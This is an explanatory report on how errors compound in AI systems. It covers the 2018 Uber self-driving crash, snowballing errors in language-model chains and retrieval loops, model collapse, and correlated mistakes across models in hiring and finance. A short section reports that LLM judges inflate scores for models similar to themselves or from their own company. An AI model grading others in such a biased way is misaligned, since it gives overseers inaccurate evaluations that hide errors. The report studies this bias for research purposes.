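On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found from the car's data that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. The car could have stopped in less than half that distance, even within Uber's limits on braking.

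| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
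| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The changes of label mattered because the prediction software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Under these assumptions, the software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

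Uber's software then delayed braking for one second. The company had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and the software did not warn the human operator when the delay began. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared, which was longer than the time left. When the delay ended, the software did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent a collision. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

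Volvo had equipped the car with its own automatic emergency brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the results probably overstate the brake's performance somewhat.

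The operator was meant to be the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its cars and for failing to guard against inattention, which is typical when people watch a machine that usually works.

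The unstable labels most likely came from a learned component, since engineers seldom write rules by hand to recognise objects in sensor data. But the NTSB attributes the failure to label her a pedestrian to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the labelling problems cannot be fully separated from the system's design. Discarding the earlier positions, delaying and limiting the brakes, and switching off Volvo's system were decisions about the system around the classifier.

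According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer delayed braking, and could brake hard to make a crash less severe. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay enabled. Uber reported that the new software, when run on the sensor data from the crash, identified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version contained other changes too, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from better rules.

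The changing label did more harm because the software did not keep its record of the pedestrian's movement when the label changed. A constant label, even a wrong one, would have let the software build up that record. The crash is therefore a good example of how a learned component can interact with the code around it. It is a weaker example of a normal accident, because Uber knew that its experimental system would make mistakes and removed safeguards anyway. Even so, the problem had not become obvious in the roughly 50,000 times Uber's fleet had driven that route.

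### The missing comparison

The Uber crash would be evidence that learning raises complexity only if a classifier with hand-written rules would have behaved differently, and such a classifier might also have alternated between labels. The other studies also lack a comparison with similar systems that have no learned parts. D'Amour and his co-authors ran controlled experiments, but they compared learned models only with one another. The interviews establish only that practitioners often encounter data problems that appear late, and the bug studies only that faults occur where code and model meet.

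For a useful comparison, researchers would build the same product twice, once with a learned component and once with hand-written rules of similar accuracy. They could then make the same changes to both versions, such as replacing a sensor, correcting an input or updating a supplier's data. They would count how many other parts of each version behaved differently and record how long engineers took to find out why. A company replacing old rules with a model could collect some of this evidence while it runs both side by side.

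Matching the two versions would be difficult because many learned components have no hand-written equivalent of similar accuracy. Sculley and his co-authors observe that developers need machine learning precisely where they cannot write down the behaviour they want. Nobody could build a rule-based image classifier accurate enough for a fair comparison with a modern learned one. Credit scoring and fraud detection are better candidates because banks have used both methods for the same decisions, although results from banking software might not apply to software in cars.

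## Experiments on errors in language-model chains and retrieval loops

Many products pass text through a fixed sequence of language-model calls, for instance to extract figures from a report, calculate with them and write a summary. If each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. If a checker after each step catches and corrects four errors in five, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 5 to 1 per cent per step, and about 90 per cent of chains succeed.

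Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a chain can be before its chance of success drops to one half. This length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy of each step. It is about 14 steps at 95 per cent accuracy, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer chains.

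Real errors are rarely independent. If half of all documents are easy and never cause mistakes, while the other half cause a mistake in 10 per cent of steps, average accuracy per step is 95 per cent. But 67 per cent of ten-step chains succeed, more than if errors were independent, because the errors cluster in the hard documents. Errors can also cause further errors, which makes flawed chains worse and harder to repair but does not change how many chains are flawless.

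Checkers' errors may not be independent either. Adding a second checker that also catches four errors in five would raise the chain's success rate from 90 to 98 per cent if the two checkers' misses were independent, but would leave it at 90 per cent if both missed the same errors.

### When one error leads to another

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. These asked whether a number was prime, whether a state had ever had a US senator who attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with yes or no and then justified it, often with a false claim. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 was prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, although their product is 9685. When the researchers asked about the false claims in a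 separate conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. The models had therefore made many mistakes that they could avoid when the conversation did not contain their earlier answer.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions that these models could not answer in one step, so GPT-4's accuracy of 17 per cent was not typical. Asking the models to reason before answering sharply reduced the error rate, but about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims.

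Newer models also build on their mistakes. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) put 200 factual questions to three models, one of which wrote out its reasoning first. Of the 600 answers, 128 contained a factual error followed by at least one claim that depended on it, although the study later set aside 17 of these because the model had hedged or refused.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how errors cluster in long answers from the Qwen3 family of models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. But after a supported claim, the larger model's next claim was unsupported only 29 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the smallest model. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 50 and 80 per cent after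 an unsupported claim. The larger model was therefore more accurate in both situations, which makes the result less alarming than the paper's title suggests.

Some of the clustering may come from difficult topics, although Chakrabarti compared only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. He also found that a common warning signal, disagreement among a model's sampled answers, was about 30 per cent weaker for errors after the first. A checker that relies on the model's apparent uncertainty could therefore miss many of them.

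Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of earlier mistakes with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

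The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of mistakes rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the record had no mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because training teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes.

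Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training rewards correct results, or because their earlier reasoning is removed from the text they see. Showing only the most recent turns also helped models that did not reason first, but this works only if the task does not require older information. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers from the same model helped only slightly.

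Models differ in how much earlier mistakes affect them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested three commercial models on spatial puzzles, with and without wrong attempts earlier in the conversation. GPT-4.1's usual success on a puzzle barely predicted its success after two wrong attempts (correlation 0.13). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

Models can also recover from an error without help. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, then made the model continue from the altered step. In 45.3 per cent of cases the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and in 26.9 per cent it corrected the error. The other 27.8 per cent ended in a wrong answer. That share was 43.0 per cent under a simpler, rule-based way of classifying the results, but by either method most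 of the errors did not lead to a wrong answer. Recovery may be harder on questions the model had not already answered correctly, which the experiment did not test.

Teaching models to recover from errors is also difficult. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise and fix artificial errors. Performance barely improved, and models that caught their own errors often repeated them.

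### Checking between steps

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested where to put checks in a pipeline for financial reports. They call its four stages agents, but each has a fixed role and place in the sequence. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews the report without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures right after the first stage. In their example, costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion, the second stage uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3 per cent rise, and the finished report attributes the rise to supply problems.

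| Checks in the pipeline | False figures surviving | Reports with no false figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| After each stage before the last | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The check after the first stage caught about three quarters of the false figures, because it could compare them directly with correct values. Once a figure had become part of a ratio or a sentence, it was much harder to match.

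However, the comparison overstates the importance of timing, because the earlier checks passed corrections to the next stage while the final check could only flag a false figure. A final check that triggered a rewrite might have done much better. The checks also had reference figures, which a real pipeline may lack. Without them, GPT-4o caught 72 per cent of the errors straight after extraction and 51 per cent in the final report.

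Even with no checks, about 40 per cent of the false figures disappeared. Most dropped out at the writing stage, probably because a report of 300 to 500 words has no room for every number. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next stage dropped the false figure but did not insert the correct one.

### Repeated translation and editing

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. They mainly used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

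Llama lost facts about four times as fast when it translated news through Thai as through French. In the most complicated chains, which used two models and four intermediate languages, the original supported only about 5 per cent of the text's facts by the tenth round and 4 per cent by the hundredth. The damage slowed because almost no supported facts were left to lose.

Simple settings could stop the decline much earlier. When Mohamed and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, almost to zero for translations through French, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning also helped.

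A text can stop changing under repeated rewriting and still be wrong. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which repeated rewriting brought a text's toxicity, positivity and difficulty towards stable values, regardless of where they started. Other properties keep drifting. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that repeated paraphrasing made medical texts sound increasingly certain. In this way, "the drug may help" could become "the drug helps" without anyone adding a new claim.

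The best evidence for more capable models comes from Laban, Schnabel and Neville's *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, using pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model saw the damaged document but not the conversation that had produced it.

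After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had damaged an average of 25 per cent of the content. The average across all 19 models was 50 per cent, but 17 of them preserved Python code almost perfectly. Newer models generally did better. GPT-4o ended with a score of 14.7 per cent, while GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, ended with 71.5 per cent.

About 80 per cent of the damage came from occasional large failures, which were drops of at least 10 percentage points in one pair of edits. Short tests are therefore misleading, because a model may edit a document correctly several times before ruining it.

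The damage grew more slowly than a constant rate of loss would predict. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3 per cent of the content in the first pair of edits. If it had preserved the same share each time, 56 per cent would have remained after ten pairs, but 71.5 per cent did. One possible reason is that some documents were easy and survived almost intact, while the damage was concentrated in others. GPT 5.4's score still kept falling, and was below 60 per cent after 100 edits.

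### How a retrieval loop works

Errors can spread through the web as well as through a chain of edits to one document. Suppose a model writes in a travel article that a museum is closed on Tuesdays, when it is closed on Mondays. Someone publishes the article, and a search engine indexes it. When a visitor asks a chatbot about the museum, the chatbot's retriever, a program that picks out relevant pages, ranks the article highly, and the model repeats the error with a citation. If another writer uses that answer in a new article, the next search finds two pages that appear to confirm each other.

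In the branching model, the error multiplies if each wrong page leads on average to more than one new wrong page. It dies out if retrievers seldom find the wrong pages, writers check the museum's own site, or few people publish what a chatbot tells them.

Retrievers can strengthen such loops by ranking machine-written text above human text with a similar meaning, a tendency researchers call source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, and retrievers built on related models may score it as more relevant for that reason.

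Later work suggests that the bias depends heavily on training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that training retrievers on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search data, consistently made them favour machine-written text. Training on another collection, NQ320K, made them favour human text, and training on a third had no consistent effect. Perplexity did not adequately explain these results. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers learn to rely on surface features that are common both in pages labelled relevant and in machine-written text. If so, developers could reduce the bias by choosing different training data.

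In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated the whole retrieval loop. They gave a model a question and real web pages, collected ten answers, and had the model expand one or more of them into articles. These articles then replaced some of the original pages or competed with them in a search, and the cycle repeated. In 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen when the researchers left out the model's articles.

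In one simulation, Druck and Smith used the question of who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only two or five. After five rounds, every name appeared either in all the answers or in none. When they repeated the simulation, different names remained, so the final list depended partly on chance.

Even one article written by the model could start this process, because the model cited its own text disproportionately often, even after the researchers accounted for page quality. The variety of answers collapsed, but the researchers did not track whether a false statement spread. They deliberately left out questions with a single correct answer, for which agreement would be desirable. They also added no new human-written pages during the simulations, which probably made collapse more likely than on the real web.

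A retriever can also filter out bad pages. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a test that included deliberately misleading pages. A standard keyword search exposed about 19 per cent of the harmful content, while ranking systems based on language models suppressed more of it. A retriever may therefore spread fluent errors and still block obviously bad pages.

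Measurements of the live web cover only parts of the loop. Druck and Smith report from their earlier work that people now publish as many AI-generated articles as human-written ones. They also found that a substantial share of the pages chatbots cite are AI-generated. Both findings rely on software that detects machine-written text and can misclassify it. They show that the parts of a loop exist, but not how often a particular error travels all the way around it.

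### Model collapse as a slower loop

Training creates a similar loop over months or years, as one model's output becomes part of the next model's training data. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes this process as fitting a model to a body of text, replacing a fraction α of the text with the model's output, and fitting again. If α is 1, no original text remains after the first round.

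Druck and Smith illustrate the danger with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is about a 16 per cent chance that no 2 comes up. If ten rolls without a 2 set the odds for the next die, neither that die nor any later one can roll a 2. With 100 rolls, the chance of missing the 2 falls to about one in 80 million, but rare outcomes can still be lost from large samples. A fact that appears once in every 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

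Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in language models in 2024. According to Druck and Smith's summary, models trained repeatedly on their own output produced less varied text, which eventually no longer resembled the original data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse does not occur if developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. If each generation adds as much synthetic text as there was real text at the start, only a tenth of the collection is real after nine generations, but all of the original text is still there to correct the model's drift.

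This result did not settle the dispute. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on such a growing mixture can perform worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a mathematical result that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from getting better at generalising.

Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues were concerned with errors that grow without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines collapse as performing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error rises and then levels off has avoided collapse by the first definition but may have collapsed by the second. There is therefore good evidence that keeping real data prevents a runaway decline,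 but weaker evidence that it prevents any loss of quality.

Because this loop is slow, a developer can test a new model before release and keep the old one if the new one is worse. But the test has to cover rare facts. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that a collapsing language model can remain fluent while its factual accuracy declines, so a test of writing quality could miss the problem.

### What determines whether errors shrink or grow

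| Setting | Error shrinks or levels off | Error grows |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | Models reason afresh at each turn | Models answer directly with their past mistakes in view |
| Financial reports | A check compares each figure with a correct value early on | The figure enters calculations and prose unchecked |
| Repeated translation | Temperature is near zero | Temperature is high, or the chain uses many languages |
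| Retrieval loops | Writers and retrievers return to original sources | Self-written pages displace original ones |
| Retraining | Developers keep real data | Synthetic data replace real data |

**Validation between steps** works best when the checker has information that the model did not use or could have misread, such as the original filing. Asking the same model to reconsider its answer adds little. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five rounds of revision with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and found almost no benefit after the first. It recommends using the computing time for independent answers or outside verification.

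**Provenance**, a record of where each piece of text came from, lets a system recognise that two pages repeating the museum's wrong closing day share one source. It also lets developers limit the amount of synthetic text in their training data. Synthetic text is difficult to identify afterwards, and *SynthSentry* points out that earlier studies of model collapse give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. Organisations that label machine-written text when they create it avoid much of this difficulty.

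*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists both keeping historical data and regularly adding new real data among the proposed remedies for model collapse. Developers probably need both for current events. An archive from 2020 could keep a model from forgetting older facts, but it could not correct an error about a museum that opened in 2025.

**A human check** can bring in outside knowledge, for instance if an editor telephones the museum. The chain experiments above had no human checkers, so they don't measure how many errors people would catch. A person who reads only the finished report would face the same difficulty as Singh and Pawar's final reviewer, which saw no sources. People may also use the models they are supposed to check. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* cites evidence that synthetic text has already entered data labels that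 companies and researchers paid online workers to write.

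## Measurements of shared errors across AI models

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it makes different ones. Similarly, a customer whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another, but this helps only if the second bank's system does not refuse her for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of general-purpose models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect every application that depends on it. It adds that models from different developers may have the same weaknesses. Many decision-makers who used to make different mistakes could then make the same ones at the same time.

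### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human reviewer, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

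Suppose only one of three candidates, Ana, can do the job, and every ranking puts her either first or last. A human reviewer ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time.

| Who ranks the candidates | Firm 1 hires Ana | Firm 2 hires Ana | Either firm hires Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer at each firm | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| The algorithm at firm 1, a human at firm 2 | 56% | 36% | 92% |
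| The algorithm at both firms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than when they used people. Two human reviewers both miss Ana 16 per cent of the time, while a shared algorithm misses her 20 per cent of the time, because a single mistake makes both firms miss her. Sharing would be worthwhile if the algorithm were right more than 84 per cent of the time.

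Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap exists for any level of human accuracy if the errors in rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its runner-up. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its competitor ranked candidates less accurately.

The theorem establishes only that the loss is possible. In the example, the loss is 4 percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

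### People whom every system rejects

A job market can work well on average even if every employer rejects some of the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. For example, if three lenders each refuse 20 per cent of applicants independently, 0.8 per cent of applicants will be refused by all three. If 4 per cent are refused by all three, that is five times the expected rate. In the paper's experiments, training several systems on the same data made them fail the same individuals more often.

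*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the same pattern in systems already in use, where improving individual models did little to reduce it. Some of the shared failures came from hard cases. In a test on skin conditions, for example, the errors of two dermatologists partly predicted where the models would fail. But neither human error nor ambiguous cases fully explained the pattern.

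The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, which was more than chance would predict. The comparison with chance matters because ten independent employers would produce the same figure if each rejected about 72 per cent of applicants. The study covers the vendor's recommendations in a market the vendor already served, so it cannot show how the same people would have fared with ten unrelated screening methods.

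In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated that comparison with real CVs and 20 language models. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If all firms used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, and with random rankings the figure would be 0.3 per cent. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer applicants than using one model, but far more than independent rankings would have. Some of those excluded were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20 per cent is not an error rate.

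A good objection to treating universal rejection as a harm of monoculture is that the number of jobs does not change when employers share an algorithm, so an interview that one person loses goes to someone else. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that applicants may even gain on average, because those whom several firms want can choose among them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. Manish Raghavan is one of the two researchers who proved the hiring theorem, so he knows the danger. The objection is weaker where places are not scarce, as with bank accounts or fraud checks, because nobody else benefits when every bank blocks the same honest customer.

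### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted only the questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. If a question has k options, one of which is correct, two models picking at random among the wrong ones would agree with probability 1/(k−1), which is one third for four options and one ninth for ten.

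On the public leaderboard HELM, where 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a public HuggingFace leaderboard, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did some with no known connection. For example, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong.

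*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. With random guessing, about 23 per cent of the models would have chosen the most popular wrong answer.

Random guessing is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If a question about Australia's capital offers Sydney, Lima and Oslo as wrong answers, two people who get it wrong will probably both say Sydney, even if they have never discussed it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models in the test to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer, and counts only agreement beyond that as a link between the pair. But for someone relying on a second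 model to catch errors, a shared mistake is just as hard to detect when it comes from a tempting wrong answer as when it comes from shared training data.

The format of a test can also make models' errors agree. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the answer options, and it came mainly from one small model.

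Tests without answer letters also find strong correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent forecasters. Three forecasters are therefore equivalent to 2.1 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, but only 1.2 at 0.77. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from different questions, and an event that surprises everyone will make all forecasts err in the same direction.

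*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions whose answers are rough quantities. It separated the random part of each model's error, which averages out over repeated runs, from the part that recurs on the same question. The recurring part correlated between models at 0.83, or at 0.60 to 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. In two tests, averaging 15 models hardly reduced the overall bias, which should have fallen by a factor of 3.9 if the models' biases had been independent. Errors in the answer key could produce the same result, but an audit flagged only 5.5 per cent of the questions, and removing them made little difference.

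Shared errors also make majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Part of the vote's shortfall is probably due to weaker models outvoting a better one.

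Figures for pairs of models understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions. Given the average correlation between pairs, a standard statistical model predicted that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11 per cent of one set and 0.5 per cent of the other. They were all wrong on 3.3 per cent (16 of 480 questions) and 3.0 per cent (6 of 200), and a gap between prediction and result remained when the pool contained only one model per provider. This is closer to the beta-factor model, in which a shared cause makes the whole group fail, than to one in which each pair has its own weakness. The counts are small enough that a few errors in the answer key would matter.

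### Whether stronger models err more alike

On the HELM and HuggingFace leaderboards, more accurate models are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to about 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. For two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74 per cent. The effect was smaller on the HuggingFace questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

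Stronger models can still make fewer shared mistakes in total, even if a larger share of their mistakes are shared. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20 questions in 100 and give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those, which makes 12 identical mistakes. Two stronger models that are both wrong on only 5 and give the same wrong answer to 80 per cent make 4. The danger is that users will see fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain. *Three Ceilings* (2026) builds an economic theory on this idea, assuming that progress removes the errors peculiar to one model faster than those common to all. It takes this assumption from the two leaderboard studies and related work without testing it.

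The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models over 62 tasks. Error patterns correlated at 0.90 on average among most of the models, but at only 0.12 between the two best, Claude and Gemini. This low correlation doesn't prove that the two fail independently, because models that drift little have less variation to correlate. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that as models grow, their errors become more consistent on easy questions but sometimes more random on the hardest. It compared runs of the same model, so its result bears on whether two users of one model would see the same mistake, not on whether different models would make it.

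### Models that mark other models' work

Companies often use one language model to judge another, and errors the two models share can inflate the scores. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the judge would get 80 right. Both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 15. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own answer. If the two give the same wrong answer on 5 of the 15, the model scores 65 + 5, or 70, which happens to be its true score. If they give the same wrong answer on 9, it scores 74.

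Kim and colleagues found this inflation in the HELM data whenever the judge was more accurate than the model it marked, and it was often larger for models from the judge's own company. *Great Models Think Alike* also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. A company that picks the strongest judge may therefore still miss the errors that its own model is most likely to make.

Asking the judge several times does not solve this. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), the judge had been highly consistent on 1,213 of 2,014 wrong judgements (60 per cent). Inconsistency was still a useful warning, since the odds of an error were about eight times as high when the judge was inconsistent. But a company that reviewed only the inconsistent cases would have missed most of the errors.

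### How concentrated supply is

Different models can make the same mistakes, and many institutions depend on the same few suppliers. The Bank of England and the FCA survey UK financial firms about this dependence. The table compares the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) with its 2026 edition, using figures from the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

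| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or uses that come from outside suppliers | About 33% | 39% |
| Top three suppliers' share of cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |
| Top three suppliers' share of model relationships | 44% | 54% |

Outside suppliers also provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms considered highly material in 2026, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a cloud supplier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, so part of the rise may not be real. The shares also count relationships rather than decisions, so a supplier that drafts e-mails for fifty banks counts as much as one that approves loans at fifty.

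Banks may be using a wider range of AI providers, but mostly within a small group. According to figures from the benchmarking company Evident, reported in Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*, OpenAI's share of AI uses at the world's 50 largest banks fell from half to a third in a year, while Anthropic and Google gained share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the three companies' combined market share at 80 per cent, though it notes that each offers several families of models with different weaknesses.

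Regulators are still working out what to measure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, surveyed its members' monitoring methods in *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025). The report proposes direct and proxy indicators and suggests ways to close data gaps. According to the FSB's announcement (2025), the report's case study examines how critical a supplier is, how concentrated supply is and how easily a bank could find a substitute.

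Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund regards dependence on a few cloud, data or model providers as the main systemic risk in the financial system's AI infrastructure. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) asks authorities to map these dependencies and plan for outages that hit many firms at once. He also warns against policies that favour a short list of approved providers, because a regulator trying to make each bank safer could leave them all exposed to the same failures. He thinks future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many systems reacting in parallel to the same information.

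A second supplier protects a bank well against outages, because one company's servers can keep running when another's fail. It offers less protection against wrong answers if both suppliers' models make the same mistakes. Assessing both risks therefore requires market-share surveys, which measure exposure to outages, and benchmarks, which measure how often models give the same wrong answers.

### What makes users of one model differ

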